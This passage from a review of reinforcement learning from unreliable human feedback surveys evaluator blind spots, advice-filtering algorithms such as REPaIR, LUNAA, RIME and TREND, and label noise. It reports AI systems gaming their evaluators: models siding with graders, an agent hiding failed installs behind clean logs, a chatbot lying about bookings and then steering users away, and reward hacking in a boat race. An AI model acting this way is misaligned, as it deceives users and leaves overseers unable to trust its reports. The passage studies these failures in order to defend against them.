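The late version often acknowledged this choice in its written reasoning. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Their tendency to side with developers over users changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

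These results suggest that more training can strengthen the pursuit of approval itself, so penalising bad behaviour may teach the model only that graders dislike it in that situation. The results come from versions of o3 without safety training and from an automated grader, so they don't show that people's judgements would have the same effect or that the released model behaved this way.

### Giving evaluators more information

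The argument depends on the evaluator's blind spot, so the obvious response is to remove that blind spot. The white lines did this for the robot hand, although OpenAI gave no success rates. In the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment, restoring the full passages greatly improved accuracy, but both the model and its evaluator received the missing text, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better-informed evaluator.

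Another program can also help the evaluator. Williams and colleagues used a language model to check conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version of the check was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the checker to detect. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. The chatbot scored better on standard safety tests, but the harmful behaviour remained.

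Other kinds of help include splitting a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, and having one model criticise the answer or two models debate it. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors. A method that finds ordinary mistakes may miss the ones that training has made hard to notice. For example, a technique that detected planted bad behaviour almost perfectly did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' faulty programs.

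Designers who know about a particular bias can correct the reward for it. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of one point would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%. They proved that such a penalty can stop sycophancy from increasing while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires a program that reliably detects when an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

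### When nobody can check the work

Lang and colleagues asked whether a designer could correct for the evaluator's limited view without giving her more information. If the designer knows exactly what she sees and what she believes about the rest, the agent can take this into account when it interprets her judgements. They tested this correction in four simulated cases where ordinary training produced the wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors.

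The correction can fail because the evaluator's judgements sometimes lack the necessary information. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show whether she values those two outcomes differently. In other tasks, her judgements contain enough information, and small errors in the designer's model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated reward.

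The evaluator can also inspect a few attempts fully and judge the rest from the log. Suppose the evaluator in the CUDA example is 20% suspicious of a silent log and r = 1, so without inspections a hidden failure scores −1.2 and a visible one −5. If she inspects one silent log in ten, hiding a failure scores worse than showing it once the penalty for being caught exceeds about 39 points. If she inspects half of them, a penalty of about 9 points is enough. Inspections also protect an honest agent from unfair suspicion by showing that it did stop after the drivers.

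This works only if a full inspection reveals what happened. An expert may find a suppressed error message in a few minutes, but might not find a subtle fault in a long program in any reasonable time. If nobody can tell a hidden failure from a success, nobody can apply the penalty, whatever its size. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator question the agent about the parts she can't see. Researchers would then need a way to get truthful answers from an agent whose training may have rewarded misleading ones. Lang and colleagues say the closely related problem of drawing out what a model knows is unsolved.

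## How an agent decides which advice to trust

To tell good advice from bad, an agent needs information besides the advice itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a similar limit for rewards. In their model, every state has a true reward, which the designer cares about, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function links the two and can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

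The theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and that, as far as the agent knows at the start, any state could have any true reward and any corruption function is possible. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Under these assumptions, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

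The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed but the sensor readings are the same. For example, a robot's sensor may read a reward of 1 when it showers and 0 when it bakes a cake. In the first world, those readings are correct. In the second, showering is worth 0 and baking is worth 1, and the sensor reverses them. The robot gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers earns 100 in the first world and 0 in the second, while one that chooses at random earns about 50 in each. Whatever the robot does, its average total true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so in at least one of them it earns at least 50 less than the maximum of 100. More experience doesn't help because the readings never differ between the two worlds.

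Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states were corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that many states had high rewards. Agents could still fail almost completely, including one that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With ten risky states, that agent's average loss could approach 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

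The agent can recover the true rewards if it can learn about each state's reward from several other states. It needs either one state where the designers have made sure the information is correct, or enough states to take a majority vote. If the information is false in at most two states, five are enough, because it is correct in at least three of them.

The theorem matters most for agents like TAMER, whose only signal is the trainer's feedback. An agent that also receives a task reward can compare the feedback with that reward, but it still has to assume that at least one of the two is reliable. The table sorts the main defences by the extra information they use.

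| Extra information | What the agent has to assume | Bad advice it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The task's reward | The reward is correct | Advice that still allows a good result |
| Earlier advice in the same state | A mistaken teacher contradicts herself | The same mistake every time |
| Signs that the teacher is unsure | Unsure teachers are wrong more often | Confident mistakes |
| Other teachers | Most of them are right | Mistakes that most of them share |
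| Checked answers, or a known accuracy | The teacher stays as accurate as before | Mistakes in situations nobody checked |

### REPaIR: checking feedback against results

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz cite this theorem in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* as their reason for requiring a correct task reward. Their algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), filters evaluative feedback before another learning method uses it. It allows for mistakes that depend on the situation. For example, a trainer who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits may praise moves towards positions the arm can't reach, but be right about everything else.

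During each episode, the agent records every state, action and piece of feedback. At the end, it adds up the task reward it earned, which is called the return. For each action that received feedback, it keeps the highest return of any episode in which this happened, written R_max(s, a). If the feedback was praise, the agent's trust in it is:

t = (R_max(s, a) − lowest R_max) / (highest R_max − lowest R_max)

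REPaIR judges feedback on an action by the best return among the episodes that included that action. It uses the best return because a good action may be followed by bad ones, but if an episode ended well, none of the actions in it can have been disastrous. To calculate its trust in praise, t, the agent finds where this return falls between the lowest and highest returns in its whole record, as a fraction from 0 to 1. For criticism, t is 1 minus this fraction. The agent keeps the feedback if t reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if t is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise discards it.

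Suppose the recorded returns range from −10 to 100, and the best return after a praised action is 60. Trust is then 70/110, or about 0.64. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues combined REPaIR with three learning methods described earlier and set different thresholds for each, so the same praise has different effects depending on the method.

| Learning method | Reverse feedback if trust is at most | Keep feedback if trust is at least | Praise with a trust of 0.64 |
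|---|---|---|---|
| Advise (policy shaping) | 0.05 | 0.35 | Kept |
| Control sharing (TAMER-P) | 0.05 | 0.85 | Discarded |
| Action biasing (TAMER-W) | 0 | 0.95 | Discarded |

If the trainer had criticised the action and the best return were still 60, trust would be 0.36, and the filter for Advise would keep the criticism too. For actions with middling results, the filter therefore passes both praise and criticism to Advise, which has to decide between them by counting labels. The filter reverses praise only if the best return is −4.5 or lower, which is close to the worst return recorded. Trust is also unreliable early in training, because an agent that has never completed the task can only compare failed attempts.

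The researchers tested REPaIR in a simulation where the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. The simulated trainer was always right in some states and always wrong in the others. Each learning method has a setting for how much it trusts the trainer. The researchers ran each method alone at ten settings and compared the results with REPaIR at a single setting of 0.8. The table shows how many of the ten settings did significantly worse than REPaIR, then how many did significantly better.

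| States with correct feedback | Advise: worse / better | Control sharing: worse / better | Action biasing: worse / better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 0 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 |

REPaIR helped most when the feedback was poor. When feedback was perfect, half of the control-sharing settings and six of the action-biasing settings did better without REPaIR. An agent that trusts perfect feedback completely can use all of it, while REPaIR discards some until the agent's returns are high enough. Advise lost less performance, probably because its lower threshold lets more feedback through.

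Beating most of the ten settings is a modest achievement, because some were badly wrong for the trainer's accuracy. The best results came from matching trust to the trainer's true accuracy, so REPaIR is useful mainly when the designer doesn't know that accuracy. Even then, it gave no clear advantage when feedback was very bad. The reported gains over an unadvised agent occurred only when at least 60% of states received correct feedback, or 80% for control sharing.

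REPaIR with Advise was also tested on a real robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a four-by-four grid. A camera system gave positive feedback for moves towards the cup and negative feedback for the rest, but the arm blocked its view completely in a quarter of the states. The robot could reliably tell whether it had grasped the cup, because its gripper closed fully only if it had missed. Total performance over 40 episodes averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 when Advise assumed an accuracy of 0.8, and 1,027 when it assumed 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44), so the experiment shows that the method can run on a robot but not that it improves learning.

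### LUNAA: three warning signs for action advice

An agent that relies on the return to judge a suggestion may find out that it was bad only after following it. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert therefore combined the return with two other signs of bad advice. Their algorithm, LUNAA, gives each suggestion three scores between 0 and 1.

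The first score, consistency, comes from the last ten suggestions in the same state. If a fraction f of them named the action now suggested, the score is:

c = max(0, (f − 0.5) / 0.5)

The consistency score is 0.6 if eight out of ten suggestions are identical, and 0 if only five are. A first suggestion scores 1 because nothing contradicts it yet. The hindsight score uses REPaIR's formula for praise, so it is high if the agent has earned a good return in an episode that included this advice. The certainty score depends on how quickly the person answered and how much their face moved while they decided.

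Trust is the lowest of the three scores. If consistency is 0.6, hindsight 0.9 and certainty 0.8, trust is 0.6, and the agent rejects the suggestion with a probability of at least 0.4. One low score is therefore enough to make the agent doubt the advice, but if that score is wrong, the agent may reject good advice. The agent's confidence in its own policy also rises over time, and the probability of rejection never falls below this confidence. This eventually protects the agent from bad advice that gets high scores on all three measures.

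Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a grid of 20 states, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 100 and entering a fire gave −100. A simulated adviser helped for 20 episodes and was right in every state but one. A comparison agent relied only on its rising self-confidence, which reduced its trust in advice equally in every state.

When the adviser chose at random among the three wrong actions in the bad state, so that her suggestions contradicted one another, LUNAA learned significantly faster than both the comparison agent and the unadvised agent, using only consistency and hindsight. When the adviser always gave the same wrong suggestion, LUNAA did no better than the comparison agent, and both learned more slowly than the unadvised agent.

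An adviser who repeats the same mistake gets a perfect consistency score, so only the hindsight score can reveal the mistake. It can do so only after the agent has earned more by doing something else, and an agent that trusts the advice rarely does anything else. The hindsight score can also stay high if the mistake is small. For example, if the agent's returns range from −100 to 95 and the wrong suggestion wastes only two steps, the agent can still earn 93 after following it, which gives a hindsight score of 193/195, or about 0.99.

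The researchers then added simulated signs of uncertainty. The adviser seemed unsure when she was wrong and sure when she was right, except 5% of the time. With these signs, LUNAA learned faster than all the other agents, even when the adviser kept repeating her mistake. It still did better than the unadvised agent when half of the correct advice looked uncertain, but worse when half of the wrong advice looked confident.

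### Do people hesitate when they are wrong?

Scherf and colleagues also asked 28 people to advise a robot arm that was sorting objects into boxes. In the first two parts of the experiment, the objects were blue or orange and the boxes had matching labels, but the robot earned its reward by sorting by weight, which only its sensors could measure. The setup encouraged people to sort by colour. They often named the wrong box but gave much better advice about when to approach or grasp an object.

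The researchers used this recorded advice to train simulated learners for eight episodes, then let them continue alone. LUNAA, again using only consistency and hindsight, learned significantly faster than the agent with rising self-confidence and an unadvised agent. It probably succeeded because the robot's states included an object's weight but not its colour. When the robot held a heavy object, people told it to use one box or the other depending on the object's colour, so their advice looked inconsistent. If the states had included colour, the same mistaken belief could have produced consistent advice.

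A third part tested whether people showed signs of uncertainty. They knew they had to sort by weight, but not the limits between light, medium and heavy. They took a median of 2.6 seconds to choose a box for unfamiliar objects and 1.2 seconds for familiar ones. Their facial movements differed too little to distinguish certain from uncertain advice. The researchers excluded seven people with beards because the software read their faces poorly.

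An agent could not have detected the mistake about colour from response times. In the part where people never learned whether the robot had sorted an object correctly, they took a median of 1.6 seconds to choose a box when they made this mistake, slightly less than the 1.8 seconds they took over other advice. They didn't know they were wrong, so they had no reason to hesitate.

People can also state how sure they are. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) describes a system in which an expert can advise that a square on a map is "likely not beneficial", and the system adjusts the probability that the agent moves there. This is simpler than reading faces, but it doesn't protect the agent from an expert who is sure of a wrong answer.

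### One trust value for the whole task

REPaIR and LUNAA judge advice separately in different states, whereas Advise uses one accuracy, C, for the whole task. Suppose a trainer is always right in 90% of states and always wrong in the rest, and the agent sets C to her average accuracy, 0.9. After she praises a bad action five times in a state she misunderstands, the basic Advise rule makes the agent more than 99.99% sure that the action is good.

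Keeping a separate trust value for each state avoids this problem but requires much more evidence. If an agent could check every label, it could use 100 labels from a trainer with an accuracy of 0.8 to estimate the trainer's accuracy with a standard error of 0.04. The table-wiping task has 53 states, so the same 100 labels would average about two per state, too few to distinguish a regular misunderstanding from an occasional slip.

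If a trainer's errors are random, a single estimate of their accuracy, C, can be enough. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz extended Advise to tasks in which an agent rarely sees the same state twice. A neural network learns from the feedback and estimates whether each action is good in a new state. The training formula includes C, so a label from a less accurate trainer has less effect on the network. The feedback's influence on the agent's choices also fades over time.

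They tested this on a simulated two-joint arm and gave the algorithm the trainer's true accuracy. Across 100 random choices of the other settings, perfect feedback raised total reward by 16% over an unadvised agent. At accuracies of 0.75 and 0.6, the difference from the unadvised agent was not significant. Carefully chosen settings gave better results, but searching for them is rarely practical when every trial takes up a person's time.

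An agent whose trust falls with time treats all advice as less useful later. The timing of this decline is hard to choose, as with the fading schedules described earlier. The gridworld agent that relied only on self-confidence was more sensitive to its settings than LUNAA.

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) let the agent choose among four methods of using advice, including reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing. The agent used one method for an episode, then raised or lowered that method's score according to the return. It also adjusted the scores of the other methods, with larger changes for those likely to have made the same moves. The agent was more likely to choose methods with higher scores. The researchers report that this worked well in Pac-Man and a pole-balancing task, with both simulated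 and human teachers.

The agent could therefore avoid a method that handled a particular teacher badly, but it could not tell which pieces of advice were wrong. None of the four methods ignored the teacher completely, although the weight of her advice fell by a fixed amount after every episode.

### Estimating accuracy during training

An agent is still learning which actions are best, so it can't measure a teacher's accuracy by checking her labels against the best actions. Several algorithms therefore estimate both together. They start with a guess about each teacher's accuracy, use it to estimate which actions are best, and then revise their guess according to how well her labels match those estimates. They repeat these steps until the estimates stop changing.

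Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added such a procedure to Advise. The agent's own policy, which comes from the task's rewards, provides the starting estimate of which actions are best. This matters because the labels alone cannot distinguish a teacher who is right 80% of the time from one who is wrong 80% of the time about a task in which good and bad actions are swapped. The rewards indicate which is more likely.

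In Pac-Man, some agents always assumed that the simulated teacher's accuracy was 0.8, while others estimated it. The true accuracy was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents with the fixed assumption did poorly whenever it was wrong, but those that estimated accuracy did well at every level. The best result came from agents that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 0.8, so estimating the accuracy was less effective than assuming the correct value.

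The researchers also tested the full method in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, using four simulated teachers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time when the agent learned alone, 80% when the teachers labelled randomly chosen actions, and 89% when they labelled the actions the agent was least sure about. Asking about uncertain actions clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much the accuracy estimates contributed, because it didn't include a comparison that weighted all four teachers equally.

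*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) describes an earlier method that estimates a teacher's accuracy separately for each state and action, then averages the estimates into one value per teacher. The average is steadier than the separate estimates, but it doesn't show which states the teacher is regularly wrong in.

### When the adviser's reliability changes

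An accurate estimate of an adviser's reliability can become outdated, because people get tired and sensors wear out. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) designed an agent that treats the adviser's reliability as a hidden variable and updates its belief after every suggestion. They represent reliability with a number λ. The probability that the adviser suggests action a in state s is proportional to e^(λQ(s, a)), so an adviser with a higher λ is more likely to suggest actions with high values.

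Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. An adviser with λ = 0 picks each of them a third of the time, while one with λ = 5 picks the best more than 99% of the time. If the agent initially considers the two equally likely and the adviser suggests the best action, the probability that her λ is 5 rises to 75%. If she suggests the worst action instead, it falls almost to zero.

The researchers tested this in a game where the agent chases an opponent it usually can't see. The table shows the average reward per chase, and numbers closer to zero are better.

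| Agent | Poor adviser (λ = 1) | Good adviser (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Obeys all advice | −13.7 | −3.3 |
| Learns the adviser's reliability | −8.0 | −2.8 |

The poor adviser's suggestions harmed the obedient agent but helped the agent that learned how reliable the adviser was. This second agent could combine several weak hints about the opponent's position without acting on each one.

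In another version, the agent had to use a turn to ask for advice. With an adviser who answered at random, an agent that assumed she was good asked about 22 times per chase, while one that learned her reliability asked about once every three chases. A third agent also allowed for her reliability changing over time. It adapted faster when reliability dropped, but it asked the random adviser nearly six times per chase, in effect checking whether she had improved. Its average reward was −12.6, compared with −11.3 for the agent that assumed her reliability was constant and −10.8 for one that never asked.

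Unlike most learners, these agents could compare each suggestion with accurate action values, because the researchers had already solved the game. An agent that is still learning may reject a good suggestion because its own values are wrong. The model of the adviser can be less exact, since the agents still gained from an adviser who followed a few simple rules rather than the model's formula.

*BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a central model that answers questions and can consult several advisers. The system starts by giving every adviser a 50% chance of being right. Each time someone or something verifies an adviser's answer, the system updates its estimate for that adviser on similar questions, so it can trust different advisers on different topics. Generalising between similar questions reduces the amount of evidence it needs. Without any verified answers, all the estimates stay at 50%.

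### Using several teachers

An agent with several teachers can compare their advice. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent asks all the other agents for advice and follows the majority. Each adviser answers only if it is familiar enough with the situation. Suppose teachers judge whether an action is right or wrong, and each is correct 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of three teachers is correct about 90% of the time, and that of five about 94%. Adding more teachers doesn't help if they all misunderstand the same part of the task.

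A vote also wastes the information in a teacher who is reliably wrong. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each teacher k a trust value αₖ that can be positive, zero or negative. Their teachers compare pairs of attempts at a task, and the algorithm models the probability that teacher k prefers attempt A to attempt B as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₖ(R(A) − R(B))))

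Here R is the learned reward, which is the same for all teachers. Suppose A's reward is one point higher than B's. A teacher with α = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −2 prefers A 12% of the time. The last teacher is as informative as the first if the agent reverses her answers. The algorithm learns the reward and the trust values together, and different teachers can judge different pairs.

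Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit both the correct reward and its opposite, much like the mirror-image worlds in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most teachers are reliable. In their simpler simulations, the algorithm found the correct sign about 99% of the time. If most teachers gave reversed advice, it could learn the opposite of the intended behaviour and distrust the few teachers who were right.

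Some mathematical guarantees apply only when every teacher chooses better options more often than worse ones. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) makes this assumption to prove that an agent's beliefs converge to the true reward as it asks teachers of different quality an unlimited number of questions. The proof also uses the teachers' accuracies to interpret their answers. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) explains that if an agent instead assumes an imperfect expert always acts optimally, the expert's mistakes can distort its beliefs, and a deceptive expert can steer it towards bad actions.

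### When the task's reward is wrong

REPaIR uses the task's reward to judge the teacher, so a mistake in the reward can make it reject good feedback. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game and earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. If a teacher told such an agent that circling is wrong, REPaIR would give her criticism a trust of 0, because episodes with circling have the highest returns on record. At all the thresholds in the table above, it would then reverse her criticism into praise for circling.

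LUNAA would have similar trouble. If the trainer suggested heading for the finish line, the agent would compare the return with what it earned in the lagoon and give the advice a low hindsight score. Trust is the lowest of the three scores, so her consistency and confidence could not make up for this. The agent's trust in her would fall as it got better at exploiting the faulty reward.

This can happen even when the reward contains no error. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues recommend simple rewards, with points for reaching the goal and penalties for a few states, because people can define them easily. But a simple reward may leave out something the trainer cares about. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded only for finishing quickly, and handling the cup roughly saves a step. The highest-reward episodes on record will then include rough handling, so REPaIR will reverse the trainer's criticism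 of it.

Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, make the opposite assumption and use people's judgements to correct the reward. Their method starts with a hand-written reward. People then compare attempts at the task, and the method uses their comparisons to learn a correction to add to the reward for particular moves. A few corrections may be enough. In the boat race, for example, removing the points for hitting the same targets repeatedly might make racing worthwhile again. On tasks with faulty rewards, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, any systematic error in people's judgements could become part of the reward.

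A designer who trusts neither source completely can check the reward carefully in a few situations, such as laboratory tests, and use those to measure the teacher's accuracy. This works only if the teacher makes similar mistakes elsewhere. As in the CUDA example, several rewards may fit the same feedback, however much of it there is. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the designer can then collect another kind of feedback or make a stronger assumption about how the existing feedback relates to the reward. If no realistic assumption narrows the possibilities enough, the existing data cannot support the intended use. In the boat race, the finishing order would provide the missing information by showing that the circling agent had lost despite its high score.

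## Learning from comparisons that contain errors

In the boat race, the finishing order could show that the reward was faulty. Many tasks have no such check because nobody can write down a correct reward. The agent then has to learn its reward from people's comparisons, so methods like REPaIR, which judge advice by the task's reward, can't be used. The agent can still look for labels that don't fit the rest, but this catches only some kinds of error.

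### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, the formula to which Hosseini and colleagues added a trust value for each teacher. Without trust values, the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

As before, R is the learned reward. A gap of 1 means people choose the better attempt 73% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%.

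To fit the reward model, a program lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. The loss for one comparison is:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the person's choice)

The loss is 0.01 if the model gave the labeled choice a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. A label that contradicts a 99% confident prediction therefore adds about as much loss as 460 labels that agree with one, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence.

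### What random errors do to the reward

Suppose that a random fraction e of the labels are reversed. A person's recorded choice is A if she prefers A and the label is correct, or if she prefers B and the label is reversed. The chance of recording A is then:

(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

The table shows what a reward model would infer from a very large number of such labels for a single pair of attempts.

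| True preference for A | True reward gap | Inferred gap at e = 0.1 | Inferred gap at e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At an error rate of e = 0.1, a 99% preference for A appears as 89%, and the reward gap shrinks from 4.6 to 2.1. A still has the higher reward, as it does at any error rate below 50%.

Large gaps shrink more than small ones, which can matter when an agent must choose between mistakes. In the table, one serious mistake lowers the reward by 4.6, and two moderate ones lower it by 4.4 in total. After 10% of the labels are reversed, the estimated reductions are 2.1 and 3.0, so the agent would choose the serious mistake. This calculation treats each pair separately, but a real reward model has to fit many overlapping comparisons, so its errors would be less regular.

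Random errors also increase the number of labels needed. For a close comparison, the number is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Compared with error-free labeling, this requires about 1.6 times as many labels at e = 0.1, about 6 times as many at 0.3 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

### Errors concentrated on one kind of behaviour

Suppose the table-wiping robot sometimes saves time by handling the cup roughly, and the camera rarely shows it. People who saw the whole attempt would prefer gentle handling 90% of the time. Comparisons between gentle and rough handling make up 10% of the data, and 80% of those labels are reversed because the rough attempt looks quicker and just as good.

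By the same formula, the gentle attempt wins only 26% of these comparisons. Its inferred advantage changes from +2.2 to −1.0, so the agent learns to be rough. Only 8% of all the labels are reversed, yet they reverse the agent's preference, which random errors on 30% of the labels could not do. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm. More labels would not help, as with the evaluator who read only a log.

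### Simulated teachers who compare attempts

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces six simulated teachers to study such errors. Each has access to the true reward of two short clips of behaviour but answers in a different way.

| Teacher | How it compares two clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it is often wrong about close pairs |
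| Mistake | Reverses the correct answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic teacher gives each step 90% of the weight of the next one, so a step ten places before the end gets 35% of the last step's weight. This error is systematic because the teacher undervalues every clip that starts well and ends badly.

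Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers but did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. A teacher may therefore do better to decline a close comparison than to force an answer.

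PEBBLE, the better of the two methods, has no defence against wrong labels, and later studies use it as the undefended baseline. Its agent first explores without feedback, earning reward for reaching varied states, so that the teacher has different behaviours to compare. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience.

### RIME: keeping, discarding and reversing labels

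*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter for incorrect labels to PEBBLE. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual exceptions, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model's prediction is probably wrong.

RIME measures disagreement by the KL divergence between the label and the model's prediction, which for a definite choice equals the loss above. It keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold:

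threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and α is 0.5. The last term allows for changes in the agent's behaviour, because even a correct label can have a high loss when the clip is of a new kind. The weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter.

If ρ is 0.1 and s is 0.5, the loss threshold is about 3.9 early in training, so RIME keeps a label if the model gives the person's choice a probability above 2%. Later, the threshold falls to about 2.9 and the minimum probability rises to 6%. If the loss exceeds 6.9, which corresponds to a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It discards labels whose loss falls between the two thresholds.

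The filter needs a reasonably accurate reward model from the start, or it will discard correct labels and keep incorrect ones, which the reward model will then train on. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the reward for reaching varied states. In a simulated walking task with 30% of labels reversed, PEBBLE scored 431, the filter alone 457, this warm start alone 483, and the two together 741.

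Cheng and colleagues tested six tasks with a simulated teacher whose random error rate went up to 30%. The table gives averages over five error rates, with ten runs at each.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | Score | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah running | Score | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged walking | Score | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button | Success | 50% | 86% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | Success | 19% | 52% |
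| Hammering a nail | Success | 26% | 42% |

RIME helped in five of the six tasks, though results in the last two varied widely between runs. It still needed more comparisons when more of them were wrong. With 10,000 comparisons, its success rate at pressing the button fell from nearly 100% at a 10% error rate to 39% at a 30% error rate. Doubling the comparisons at the 30% error rate raised success to 80%. The researchers supplied more comparisons at the higher error rates, which also affects the averages in the table.

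In a test of RIME, five students with no background in robotics taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts. Yet from 100 comparisons, the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME significantly outperformed PEBBLE.

People can disagree with a written reward without being mistaken. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, a 2026 paper, found that people's choices contradicted the reward in 55% and 60% of comparisons in two datasets from a simulated robot hand. People may have misjudged the hand's movements, or they may have cared about something the reward omitted.

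### Newer defences

RIME's reward model selects its own training data, so it can repeatedly confirm its own errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reduces this risk by training three reward models. Each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss and passes them to another model for training. The models start with different random weights and receive the data in different orders, which makes them less likely to make the same mistakes.

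TREND also gives the agent one to three expert demonstrations. The agent imitates them before the comparisons begin and keeps learning from them afterwards, so part of its training doesn't depend on the labels.

The researchers tested TREND on three robot-arm tasks with 20–40% of labels reversed at random. With 40% reversed, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time in every task. In the button task, PEBBLE failed completely, TREND's three models without a demonstration succeeded about 40% of the time, and full TREND about 90%. PEBBLE and RIME still did worse than TREND when given the same demonstrations.

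In the hammer task, about 80% of the labels that TREND selected were correct, up from 60% before filtering. Out of 100 labels, it would keep 48 correct and 12 wrong ones. It would also discard 12 correct labels, which is a disadvantage when labels are scarce.

Random reversals are the easiest case for these filters. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depended on the clips. In some versions, the teacher made mistakes when two clips looked alike or differed greatly in the force the robot used. In others, the teacher made mistakes on the pairs that the reward model was least able to distinguish. They tried eight patterns on three simulated robots and compared each with the same number of random errors.

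With 10% of labels wrong, patterned errors led to lower scores than random errors in 20 of the 24 cases. In the running task with 30% wrong, RIME averaged 473 with random errors but 182 when the errors fell on the pairs its model was least sure about. The model gives both choices in these pairs a similar probability, so a wrong label has a low loss and passes the filter. In most settings, at least one method with no explicit defence against wrong labels did better than RIME.

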